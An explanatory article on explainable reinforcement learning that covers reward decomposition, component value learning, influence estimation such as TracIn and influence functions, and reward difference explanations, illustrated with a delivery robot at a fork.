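# Reward Decomposition and Influential Training Experiences in Reinforcement Learning

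## The agent, its reward and its training data

Reward decomposition and training data attribution are two ways of explaining what a reinforcement learning agent has learned. The agent is a program that learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward that rates the result of each action, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Engineers train game players, robot controllers and large language models this way. The finished agent is usually a neural network, and people cannot read the reasons for its actions from its parameters, the thousands or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Reward decomposition splits the reward into named parts and learns to forecast each one. Training data attribution searches the record of training for the moments that pushed the agent towards a behaviour.

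The two share a vocabulary, and one small example is enough to introduce most of it.

### A robot at a fork

A delivery robot carrying a parcel stands at a fork in a corridor. The short branch reaches the door in two steps, but the first step crosses a wet patch, where the robot slips half the time but can continue afterward. The long branch is dry and takes three steps. The robot loses 1 point for the energy used in each step, loses 4 points for a slip, and gains 10 points for delivery.

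The *state* is the situation the agent faces, here "at the fork, carrying a parcel". The *actions* are taking one branch or the other. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after each action: −1 for an ordinary step, −5 for a step with a slip, and 9 for the step that reaches the door. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. A policy can involve chance, and early in training this robot might take each branch half the time.

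A *discount factor* makes later rewards count for less. A factor of 0.9 multiplies a reward by 0.9 for each step of delay, so the 9 points at the door are worth 8.1 from one step away and 7.29 from two. The *action value*, or Q-value, is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes a given action and then follows its policy. The short branch has a value of −1 − 2 + 8.1 = 5.1, where −2 is the expected penalty from a slip at even odds. The long branch is slightly better, at −1 − 0.9 + 7.29 = 5.39. With a discount factor of 0.5, the short branch is better, at 1.5 against 0.75, so the same rewards can lead to either behaviour.

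An action value is specific to an agent, because it depends on the policy the agent follows after the action. The policy makes no difference after this fork, because no choices remain. In a building with more junctions, the value of the long branch would drop if the robot tended to make wrong choices later.

The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average in that state. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) writes it as the action's value minus the state's value, which is the average action value under the policy. Our coin-flipping robot averages 5.245 at the fork, so the long branch has an advantage of +0.145 and the short branch has an advantage of −0.145.

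The training algorithm isn't given these figures. It works from single runs and compares each with the estimate of a *critic*, a learned function that predicts values during training and is separate from the policy. Suppose the critic's estimate at the fork is exactly right. A crossing of the wet patch without a slip still returns 7.1 points, for an estimated advantage of +1.855, and training then pushes the robot towards the worse branch. A crossing with a slip returns 3.1 points, for an estimated advantage of −2.145, and pushes it away. The advantage averages −0.145 only over many crossings. Now suppose the critic is wrong and predicts 6. A normal run down the long branch returns 5.39, for an estimated advantage of −0.61, and the better action becomes less likely. More data usually corrects such errors, but each was still a training step that moved the agent in the wrong direction.

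### One round of training

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is the standard algorithm for turning advantages into a better policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). In each round, the current policy acts for a fixed number of steps, often in several copies of the environment at once, and the algorithm records what happened in a buffer. It then estimates an advantage for every step and makes several passes over the buffer in small batches, adjusting the policy's parameters after each batch. The next round starts with the updated policy and a new buffer.

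Each entry in the buffer is called an *experience*. Under PPO, it contains the state, the action, the reward, the log-probability the policy gave that action at the time, the critic's value estimate and the advantage estimate (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Snapshot of Influence*). A whole sequence of steps is called a *trajectory*, or *rollout*.

The update makes actions with positive advantage more likely and actions with negative advantage less likely. Going over the same data several times can carry this too far, so PPO limits it. Let r be the ratio of an action's new probability to its probability when the robot took it, and A the advantage estimate. PPO maximises the average over experiences of

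min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

where "clip" holds r inside the stated range and ε is typically 0.2. If the robot took the long branch at probability 0.5 and the advantage was positive, that experience stops pushing once the probability passes 0.6. The minimum makes the limit one-sided: if the probability has drifted the wrong way, to 0.3 say, the experience keeps its full pull. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2. Without any limit the average was −0.39, dragged below zero by a very bad result on one task.

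For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a rollout is one generated response. PPO works here too, but its critic is typically another model of about the same size as the policy, and accurate values for the earlier tokens are hard to learn because the reward usually arrives only at the last one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gave these reasons for dropping the critic and using group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, 64 in the original experiments, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, unless a separate model scores the reasoning step by step. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

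If one of four answers is right (reward 1) and three are wrong (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three of the four were right, each right answer would get only +0.58. An answer's advantage therefore depends on the rest of its group, and removing one answer changes the advantages of the others. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, the model learns nothing from the group except through the penalty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that practitioners often use far more samples per prompt with GRPO than with other methods, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on comparison with the others in its group.

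PPO and GRPO are both *online* methods, meaning the agent learns from data that its current policy has just produced. *Offline* training uses a fixed collection of data gathered beforehand, perhaps by other agents or by people. DeepSeekMath compares the two by fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers, sampled either from the starting model (offline) or from the current model as training went on (online). The two versions did about equally well early on, when the current model was still close to the starting model, but the online version did clearly better later.

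Online training also makes attribution difficult. Hu and colleagues describe a circular dependency in which earlier experiences shape the policy, which then produces later experiences. Deleting a record from a fixed log leaves the other records unchanged, but if the robot had never had its first slip, it might have crossed the wet patch more often the next day, and that day's buffer would hold different entries. Anyone doing online attribution therefore has to decide whether a "what if" question should keep the original later data (*replay*) or let the changed agent gather its own (*recollection*).

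### Where the two methods sit

Researchers in explainable machine learning use two distinctions that help classify these methods. A *local* explanation covers one decision, such as which way the agent turned at a fork, while a *global* explanation describes the whole policy. An *intrinsic* explanation comes from a model that people can read directly, such as a small decision tree. A *post hoc* explanation is produced after training, for a model that wasn't designed to be readable.

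Attribution is post hoc by this definition, and local when it explains a single choice. Reward decomposition is also local, but it fits "post hoc" less neatly. In the version that *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) describes, the explanation comes afterwards, but the designer has to plan for it by splitting the reward before the agent starts learning.

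Milani and colleagues sort the field by which part of the agent an explanation addresses. *Feature importance* methods identify what in the input affected a decision, such as the patch of the camera image that made the robot turn. *Policy-level* methods summarise long-run behaviour, for example with a set of representative trips through the building. A third group, *learning process and MDP*, covers explanations based on the agent's training or on its Markov decision process (MDP), the formal description of a task: its states, actions, rewards, discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Reward decomposition and the search for influential training points both belong to this group because they explain a choice by the agent's rewards or its training experiences.

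Qing and colleagues object that the categories in this grouping overlap. For example, some methods classed as policy-level summaries also identify influential training points. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers, finds no consensus on any taxonomy, and sorts methods by what they explain and how. The overlap is real, but it does little to weaken the case for pairing rewards with experiences. Milani and colleagues even proposed combining the two, so that a user could see which experiences had shaped the forecast for each part of the reward. There was little work on either at the time, and their table of representative papers has four entries for decomposing rewards and two for identifying training points.

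### What one experience did

To describe the effect of an experience, we first have to choose a *target function*, the quantity whose change we want to explain. For the robot, a natural choice is the log-probability of taking the long branch at the fork.

The simplest measure of influence is the *leave-one-out effect*, which is the change in the target when the agent is retrained without one experience. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces the idea back to diagnostics for linear regression and notes that measuring the effect for every item in a dataset of n items takes n + 1 training runs. This count assumes that training twice on the same data gives the same model. Modern training uses random starting points and random ordering, and the resulting noise easily hides the effect of one item, so each comparison needs many repeats. The validation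 experiment in *LoRIF* (2026) took 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of 50 examples on a small language model over 50 random seeds, with a training set of only 1,024 sequences.

The measure also underestimates the effect of repeated experiences. Suppose the robot slipped a hundred times in training. Removing any one slip changes almost nothing, so the measure gives each an effect near zero, even though together the slips are why the robot takes the long way round. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, raise this objection for datasets with copies or near copies. It applies to reinforcement learning because the buffer is full of near copies.

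*Influence functions* estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them to modern machine learning from robust statistics. They estimate how the trained parameters would shift if an example's weight in the training loss (the error that training minimises) rose by a tiny amount. They calculate this shift from the example's gradient and the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that measures how strongly the rest of the data constrains the parameters. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the predictions closely matched the results of actual retraining.

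The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a convex loss. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that neural networks rarely meet this condition, and the usual fixes shift the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect. In their tests on language models trained with up to 5.6 billion tokens, high-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the grammatical pattern or fact under study. The mismatch is more basic in online reinforcement learning, because the agent keeps replacing its data and so never minimises one fixed loss.

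TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, gives up on the counterfactual and keeps accounts instead. Each time training uses an experience, the parameters move a little, and the target function moves with them. TracIn adds up those movements. A *gradient* is a list with one number per parameter, giving the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. Write ∇f for the gradient of the target and g(z) for the experience's gradient, meaning the direction in which experience z pushes the parameters. With learning rate η, the size of the step, the score is

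TracIn(z) = Σ η · ( ∇f · g(z) ),

summed over all the updates that used z, with both gradients taken at the parameters of that moment. For batches, each term is divided by the batch size.

The inner product in the brackets multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. If the robot has two parameters, the target's gradient is (1, 2) and the experience's gradient is (2, −0.5), then the inner product is 1 × 2 + 2 × (−0.5) = 1. The experience hurts through the second parameter but helps more through the first, so it helps overall. At a learning rate of 0.1, the log-probability of the long branch rises by about 0.1, which raises the probability from 0.50 to roughly 0.55. PPO goes over its buffer more than once, so it may use the same experience again after the gradients have changed. If the inner product is −0.5 on the second pass, that update adds −0.05 and the total score falls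 to 0.05.

This linear approximation is accurate for small steps. On a small digit classifier, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual change in loss at each update. Storing the parameters at every update is impractical for long runs, so most users compute the inner products at a few saved checkpoints, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes may reduce accuracy. Garima and colleagues also gave wrong labels to a tenth of an image dataset and ranked the images by each one's influence on its own loss. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with under 50% for influence functions and one other method. This is good evidence that the scores reflect something real, but finding wrong labels is much easier than explaining an agent's choice.

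TracIn is simple, but it measures only the direct effect of an experience at each update. It leaves out how that effect changed later updates and, in online training, how it changed the data the agent went on to collect.

Papers differ in the sign they give influence scores. Koh and Liang measure how extra weight on an example changes the loss, so a positive score marks a harmful example. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the opposite sign, so a positive score means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) subtract the target with the experience from the target without it, but they also negate the target, which stands in for the agent's return, so the two reversals cancel. From here on, a positive influence score means that the experience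 raised the target function, and the leave-one-out effect is the target with the experience minus the target without it. A positive score can still mark a harmful experience, for example when the target is the probability of driving into a wall.

When a robot has just turned into the long corridor, we still need to find out which rewards the agent expects from this choice and which training experiences led it to choose this way.

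## Splitting the reward and learning a value for each part

At the fork, the delivery robot's action values were 5.39 for the long branch and 5.1 for the short one. These totals show which branch is better but not why. The reward has three parts, though (energy, slips and delivery), and we can work out the expected discounted total for each part separately:

| Action | Energy | Slips | Delivery | Total |
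|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short branch | −1.9 | −2 | +9 | 5.1 |
| Long branch | −2.71 | 0 | +8.1 | 5.39 |

The long branch loses 0.81 more to energy use and 0.9 more to later delivery, but its expected slip penalty is 2 points smaller, so its total value is 0.29 higher. Each named part of the reward is a *reward component*, and each number under it is a *component value*, which is the action value for that component alone under the policy the agent actually follows.

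A real agent has to learn these numbers. The designer first changes the reward function to return a list with one number per component instead of their sum. The critic then gets one output per component, usually as separate "heads" on a shared neural network, and each head learns to predict its part of the reward. The agent adds up the heads' outputs for each action and takes the action with the highest sum. The task doesn't change, because the total reward is the same.

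### Why the values add up

Let R_c(s, a) be the reward for component c when the agent takes action a in state s, and let the full reward R be the sum of these over all components. Write γ for the discount factor and E for the average over all trajectories that start with action a in state s and then follow the policy. The action value is

Q(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

= E[ Σₜ γᵗ · Σ_c R_c(sₜ, aₜ) ]

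= Σ_c E[ Σₜ γᵗ · R_c(sₜ, aₜ) ]

= Σ_c Q_c(s, a).

The sum over components can move outside the average because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even when the components are closely related, as energy and delivery time are for the robot. If the full reward is a weighted sum, the weights move outside in the same way. A designer can then compute the policy's value under new weights without relearning any component, as MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which extends the method to agents with a separate policy network.

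The derivation requires all the components to share a discount factor and every average to run over the same trajectories, which means the same policy. The policy doesn't have to be good. But if we evaluate delivery under one policy and slips under another, the two values no longer add up to the value of any policy the robot could follow.

### Which next action?

That mistake is easy to make because most agents update their values after every step instead of averaging over complete runs. Each update moves the old estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, which requires assuming a next action. The standard algorithm, *Q-learning*, uses the action with the highest value, but when each part of the reward has its own value, the best next action for delivery may not be the best for avoiding damage.

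*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes an agent made of subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process. Each subagent sends its action values to an arbitrator, which picks the action with the highest total value. If the subagents learn with *Sarsa*, an algorithm that updates its values using the action the whole agent takes next, the result is a globally optimal policy. If each subagent runs its own Q-learning instead, the agent's behaviour is suboptimal.

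Fourteen years later, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, chose separate Q-learning anyway because they wanted faster learning. A head that predicts the reward from one piece of fruit can ignore the other fruit, so it has a much simpler function to learn. In a small game with ten possible fruit locations and one head for each, their Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) clearly outperformed a standard deep Q-network built on the same layers. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, a version with extra knowledge of the game scored 25,304 points, against 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier learning method. They acknowledged that acting on the summed values generally gives a reasonable policy, not an optimal one.

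For an explanation the cost is higher, because the reader takes the numbers as forecasts. Suppose an agent must first take a forced step that earns nothing. It then chooses between action a, which brings +10 for delivery and −8 for damage, and action b, which brings +3 for delivery and no damage. There is no discounting. Action a totals 2 and action b totals 3, so the agent will choose b. The value of the forced step depends on which next action the updates plug in:

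| Next action in the update | Delivery | Damage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each component's own best | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A random one | 6.5 | −4 | 2.5 |
| The agent's own, with 10% of choices made at random | 3.35 | −0.4 | 2.95 |
| The best for the sum | 3 | 0 | 3 |

With separate updates, the delivery head learns 10 because its update uses the value of a, while the damage head learns 0 because its update uses the value of b. No policy can earn their sum of 10. The error can also change what the agent does. Suppose the agent could skip the forced step and take 5 points for delivery immediately. It would compare 5 with 10, take the forced step, choose b and end up with 3.

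Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, traced the error to a swap of two operations. The correct target is the maximum of a sum, but separate updates compute a sum of maxima, which can never be smaller. The values are therefore too high wherever the components have different best next actions. Suppose an agent can stand still or go to one of two goals, each worth 1 point, and reaching either ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, going to a goal is worth 1, but standing still looks worth 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, because each head's value is computed as if the agent will go to that head's goal next. The agent therefore stands still forever. Laroche and colleagues call such a state an *attractor*. They found one in a maze game with fruit and two ghosts, where an agent with separate updates and a discount factor of 0.9 walked to the middle and stayed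 there until a ghost came too close. Lowering the factor to 0.4 fixed this and gave near-optimal play, but the agent became very unstable when the researchers added noise to the rewards.

Using a random next action avoids the swap, since all the components then share one policy. HRA got its best results in the fruit game this way, and its Ms. Pac-Man heads also learned values for random movement. The component values add up to the correct total for an agent that moves at random. An agent that chooses actions using these values is too cautious. Laroche and colleagues note that it would avoid crossing a bridge, because an agent moving at random tends to fall off.

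Sarsa comes much closer, but its values reflect the random actions that agents take to explore during training and usually stop taking afterwards. The values in the table therefore include 0.4 points of damage that the trained agent would never incur.

In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, took up the method for the purpose of explanation and gave it an update that matches the finished agent. After a step from state s to state s′, the update first finds the best next action for the sum,

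a⁺ = the action a′ that maximises Σ_c Q_c(s′, a′),

and then uses that action for every component:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q_c(s, a) + α · ( r_c + γ · Q_c(s′, a⁺) ),

where r_c is the reward just received for component c and α is the learning rate. HRA differs only in leaving out the sum when it picks the next action. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) prints both rules, and the summation sign is the whole difference between them.

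Juozapaitis and colleagues borrowed the update from work on teams of agents, where nobody had proved that it converged. They proved that it does for agents that store each value in a table, under the usual conditions for Q-learning: the agent keeps updating every state–action pair, and the learning rates shrink, but not too quickly. Each Q_c then converges, with probability one, to the correct value for its component under the optimal policy. The total converges because adding the updates over all components gives ordinary Q-learning. For the individual components, the usual argument that each update shrinks the error doesn't apply early in training, because the shared next action can change for reasons unrelated to a given component. The proof shows that the argument does apply after a finite number of updates.

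When two actions tie, the component values can depend on which one the policy picks. If action a led to 7 points of damage instead of 8, both actions would total 3, and the forced step could have component values of 10 and −7 or of 3 and 0. Each pair is correct for a different optimal policy, so an explanation should report any near-tie.

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested the method in Cliffworld, a grid with gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster. The grid is small enough to calculate the true values exactly. They used neural-network versions of all three learning rules. The shared-action and Sarsa versions both learned the optimal policy, and their component values were very close to the true ones, so exploration did little harm here. HRA failed, and in the cell directly below the treasure its agent walked into a wall until the episode ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode,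 while hitting the wall seemed to leave both the treasure and some gold to collect. This looks like another attractor, which the separate component values made visible.

Even so, some work on explanation still uses HRA's rule. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, updated each head individually and showed people the results as the rewards the agent expected. In one of their two environments, they checked that splitting the reward left the agent's learning comparable, but an agent can perform well even when its values are inconsistent. Whether a chart of component values can be trusted therefore depends on which next action the training code used.

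### Choosing the components

Any reward can be split in infinitely many ways, and the best split depends on its purpose. Van Seijen and colleagues wanted each component to depend on as few features of the state as possible. Their Ms. Pac-Man agent had close to 1,800 value functions, too many for a person to use to understand why it chose an action. Juozapaitis and colleagues used eight components for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, and Septon and colleagues used three for a highway driving task and four for Ms. Pac-Man.

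More components also mean more functions to learn, and MacGlashan and colleagues found that a naive split made their agents perform significantly worse until they changed the training. A split can also help. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) trains an image generator on three rewards at once, and a critic with one head per reward beat a single-head critic on all three. This is probably because the rewards differ in scale and meaning, so they interfere when the critic predicts them with one number.

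Penalties should usually have their own component. The highway agents of Septon and colleagues lost 3 points for a crash, but their three heads covered only the positive rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping right. A chart of those heads therefore omits the crash penalty, which is important in driving. A separate penalty head also helps detect errors, because the value of a component that only subtracts points can't be above zero. Juozapaitis and colleagues found large positive values for such components in their HRA lander. They traced the fault to the optimiser, Adam, which produced small positive values early in training that later updates amplified. The error would have been very hard to notice in a single total.

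Designers also add their own rewards. In Ms. Pac-Man, Van Seijen and colleagues added a 1,000-point penalty for touching a ghost, which the game's score doesn't include. The agent avoided ghosts so strongly that it struggled to finish levels when only a few pellets remained. They fixed this by rescaling the summed value of all the point-scoring heads to between 0 and 1 and cutting the ghost weight to 10. After such a change, the agent no longer acts on a plain sum of rewards, so a chart in the original points would misstate the trade-off.

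*Shaping* terms are extra rewards that guide an agent towards a goal it would rarely reach by chance, such as a small bonus for each metre closer to the door. One kind, *potential-based* shaping, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The designer gives every state a score Φ and adds a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. Over a trajectory that starts in s, the intermediate scores cancel in the discounted sum. If the final score is zero, the sum is −Φ(s) whichever action the agent takes first. So the component value of a potential-based term should be the same for every action in a state. If it differs, either the shaping is affecting the choice or the head is inaccurate.

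Shaping is worth keeping separate from the reward it is meant to support. In Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues gave the shaping terms for angle, leg contact, distance and velocity a component each. They were surprised to find that these terms determined almost all of the agent's choices, even close to the landing pad, where they expected the crash penalty to matter most. Merging shaping with the landing bonus would have hidden this, because the agent would have appeared to be choosing actions for the landing bonus.

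The components of a decomposed reward must add up to the total, though each can be any function of the state. Some rewards are not written as sums. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a language model to break hard questions into smaller ones and multiplies a quality score by a format score, so a good answer in the wrong format earns nothing. The simplest option is to keep the product as one component. Another is to rewrite quality × format as quality − quality × (1 − format). An answer with quality 0.8 and format 0 then gets +0.8 for quality and −0.8 for "quality lost to bad format". The second component depends on both scores, and its name should make that clear. Taking logarithms also turns a product into a sum, but the logarithm of zero is undefined, and maximising the average logarithm is not the same as maximising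 the average reward.

That model trains with GRPO, which has no critic to split. If the reward is additive, we can instead split the advantage by subtracting each component's group mean and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the total reward. If we divide each component by its own standard deviation, the parts no longer add up to the advantage used to train the model.

### What can wait until after training

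Septon and colleagues classify reward decomposition as an intrinsic method because training builds the components into the values that the agent acts on. This is accurate for an agent that picks the action with the highest sum of component values. In PPO, a separate policy network picks the action, and the component values affect that network only through training.

The values can also be learned post hoc, because the derivation holds for any fixed policy, including a finished one whose designers never thought about components. An engineer can freeze the policy, run it, record each part of the reward at every step, and train a new critic for each component, always using the frozen policy's next action in the update. If the new critics are accurate, they give the policy's component values.

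Learning a value for each part of the reward requires two kinds of data. The first is the separate reward components, either logged or recomputed from the recorded states. A log of total rewards alone is not enough. The second is data on the actions the agent rejects. If a robot always takes the long branch, the logs contain no data on the short one, so the engineer must force it down the short branch a few times and then let the policy take over. With a good simulator, the engineer can skip the critics and average over simulated runs.

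Fitting critics afterwards can't recover what the agent's original critic expected. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proves a version of this. In its example, an agent can go up or down, and the best route either way ends in a reward of 2. Both first actions have a value of 2, so the starting state's value doesn't show which route the agent expects to take. The proof only covers inferring expectations from values, and running the policy would still show which way the agent goes.

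The distinction matters when an agent's expectations are wrong. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack player on a small, fixed set of past hands. It stopped drawing cards too early because it overestimated its chance of going over 21. A critic fitted later to fresh hands would learn the real, lower chance, which would not explain the player's caution. To explain it, we need a record of what the player had learned to expect.

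One solution is to learn a *belief map* alongside the action values. For each state and action, the map stores the expected discounted number of future visits to every state–action pair. Multiplying these numbers by the corresponding rewards and adding the results gives the action value. The match is exact if the agent uses tables and initializes them all to zero. The agent has to learn the map from the start of training, but because the map contains no rewards, the designer could choose the reward components afterward. Multiplying the map by one component would then give a value for that component that matches the agent's expectations. The guarantee of an exact match doesn't hold for neural networks, and a full map is impractical when there are many states.

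The agent must therefore be trained with components from the start if it is to act on their sum, if the designer wants to catch errors such as positive penalties during training, or if the explanation should show the agent's own forecasts. Critics fitted after training are enough to predict what the policy's choice will lead to, and they may be more accurate.

### Splits that nobody wrote by hand

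Sometimes the designer has only the total reward, such as the score of a video game. An algorithm can try to find the components, but many splits add up to the total, including trivial ones such as two equal halves, or the whole reward plus a component that is always zero. The algorithm needs a further rule to exclude these.

Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, split the reward into components that an agent can each collect without collecting the others. Their algorithm trains a policy for each component, increasing how much each policy collects of its own component and reducing how much it collects of the others. They tested it on a five-by-five grid with a reward in each corner. With four components, each corner got its own component, and with two, each component covered half of the grid. Some runs collapsed early in training, and in one of these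 all four corners ended up in a single component. The method also has to restart the environment from chosen states, which is easy in a simulation but often impossible elsewhere.

*RD2* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020) instead bases its rule for splitting the reward on information. Each component should depend on as few state features as possible and use some feature that the others don't. The network learns a mask for each component, which selects the features that the component can use. Training favors masks that select few features and differ from one another, and components that add up to the observed reward.

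RD2 was tested in a game where finding treasure earns 2 points and bumping into a monster loses 2. An agent that does both at once gets a total of zero, the same as on a step where nothing happens. RD2 learned only from totals, yet it predicted component rewards of +1.92 and −1.84 when both events happened and values near zero when neither did. Grimm and Singh's method couldn't distinguish the two cases because it gives each component a share of the total, so every component is zero when the total is zero.

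RD2 also separated rewards in Atari games. In Up'n Down, one component responded when the player's car jumped on another car, and the other responded when the player hit a flag. RD2 numbers its components but doesn't name them, so Lin and colleagues identified them by checking which parts of the image each one depended on. This method is harder to use when a component doesn't match a single object.

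Often the reward has named parts, but the program that computes it returns only the total. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4.1 rewrite such a program so that it returned each part separately. Their agent controlled two pumps that fed four connected water tanks. Its reward penalised the squared error in the water level of each of the two lower tanks and, with a much smaller weight, sudden changes to the pumps. Because the agent had already finished training, the researchers used the post hoc approach without new critics, simulating the agent's future from a given state and adding up each part of the reward along the way.

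The simulated parts add up to the reward from the environment, but the agent was trained with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that adds a bonus for keeping actions varied. MacGlashan and colleagues treat that bonus as one more component, and without it the simulated sum won't match the critic the agent learned from.

TalkToAgent uses two more language-model agents to check generated code and suggest repairs. The reliability tests that Kim and colleagues describe measure how well the system writes alternative control policies, so they give little evidence about how well it splits rewards. An easy partial test of reward splitting would be to run the original and rewritten programs on the same recorded steps and compare the totals. This would catch a missing or duplicated term, but a person would still have to read the code to find a mislabeled one.

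## Explaining one choice by its reward parts

With component values for two actions, we can explain an agent's preference by subtracting one list from the other. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the result a *reward difference explanation*. For a chosen action a₁, an alternative a₂ and a component c, each entry is

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂).

Each entry is a reason for the chosen action if it is positive and against it if it is negative. The entries add up to the difference between the two action values. At the delivery robot's fork, the entries comparing the long branch with the short one are −0.81 for energy, +2 for slips and −0.9 for delivery, so avoiding slips is the only reason to take the long branch.

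A component can have a large value and still have little effect on the choice. Delivery is worth 9 points on one branch and 8.1 on the other, far more than slips on either, but slips differ more between the branches. MacGlashan and colleagues applied this idea to continuous actions, such as a steering angle, where there is no obvious second action to compare against. Their *influence* metric is the change in the policy's next update when one component is removed from the total. Because the total is a sum, this depends only on how steeply that component's value changes around the chosen action. In one run of a simulated two-legged walker on rough ground, the reward for moving forward had the most influence most of the time. The penalty for falling had the most influence when the walker nearly fell into a pit and again when it got stuck.

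### The smallest sufficient set of reasons

A chart with eight or ten bars is hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a *minimal sufficient explanation*. It has two parts: the fewest advantages that outweigh all the disadvantages, and the fewest disadvantages that make all of those advantages necessary. Suppose a robot prefers one route to another with these differences:

| Delivery | Time | Comfort | Energy | Wear | Total |
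|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | +3 | +1 | −6 | −1 | +2 |

The selection takes four steps:

1. Add up the sizes of the negative differences. This gives the disadvantage, d = 6 + 1 = 7.
2. Take the positive differences from largest to smallest, and stop once their sum is greater than d. Delivery gives 5, and delivery with time gives 8, so these two form the positive set, MSX⁺.
3. Add up MSX⁺ without its smallest member. This gives the "just-insufficient advantage", v = 8 − 3 = 5.
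4. Take the negative differences from largest to smallest in size, and stop once their sum is greater than v. Energy alone gives 6, so it forms the negative set, MSX⁻.

The robot therefore chooses this route because faster travel and a better delivery together outweigh all the disadvantages. Energy use is the critical disadvantage because it would outweigh the better delivery if the route were not also faster.

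Both comparisons are strict, which causes problems in some cases. If wear were −2, the disadvantage would be 8. Delivery and time would only equal that, so MSX⁺ would also need comfort. The just-insufficient advantage would then be 8 too, and because the negative differences would total exactly 8, no set of them could exceed it and MSX⁻ would not exist. When the chosen action is at least as good on every component, Juozapaitis and colleagues write that both sets are empty, but their formula for MSX⁺ requires a sum greater than zero, and an empty set sums to zero. Software needs a separate rule for each of these cases.

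Components outside the set can matter as much as those inside it. With three advantages of 4 points each and one disadvantage of 7, any two advantages are sufficient. The definition breaks ties by larger sum and then by alphabetical order, so here the user sees the two advantages whose names come first in the alphabet. In 2009, Omar Khan, Pascal Poupart and James Black had proposed an earlier definition for planning problems. It assumes that every component left out has its worst possible value, which makes its explanations larger. Juozapaitis and colleagues use the predicted disadvantages instead, because the agent's preference depends on those.

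Juozapaitis and colleagues tried both kinds of explanation on Lunar Lander. The minimal sets showed that the shaping terms dominated, and a reward difference explanation helped diagnose an agent trained with HRA's separate updates, which never learned to land. Before one crash, the agent preferred doing nothing because this avoided the penalties for fuel, speed and tilt. It was crashing early to escape further penalties. These diagnoses are useful, but they are case studies. The researchers did not measure how often the minimal sets were right, even in Cliffworld, where they had exact values to compare with.

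### Splitting the value by time

A reward difference explanation can hide why a component differs. The robot's −0.9 for delivery comes from a delay of one step, but a 10% chance of losing the parcel on the short route's schedule would give the same number. Splitting the differences by step as well as by component separates the two cases:

| Long minus short | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
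| Energy | 0 | 0 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| Slips | +2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Delivery | 0 | −9 | +8.1 | −0.9 |
| Total | +2 | −9 | +7.29 | +0.29 |

The robot gives up 9 points at step 2 and gets 8.1 at step 3, which shows that the parcel arrives later but just as reliably. A 10% risk of losing the parcel would instead lower the expected reward by 0.9 points at step 2 and leave step 3 unchanged.

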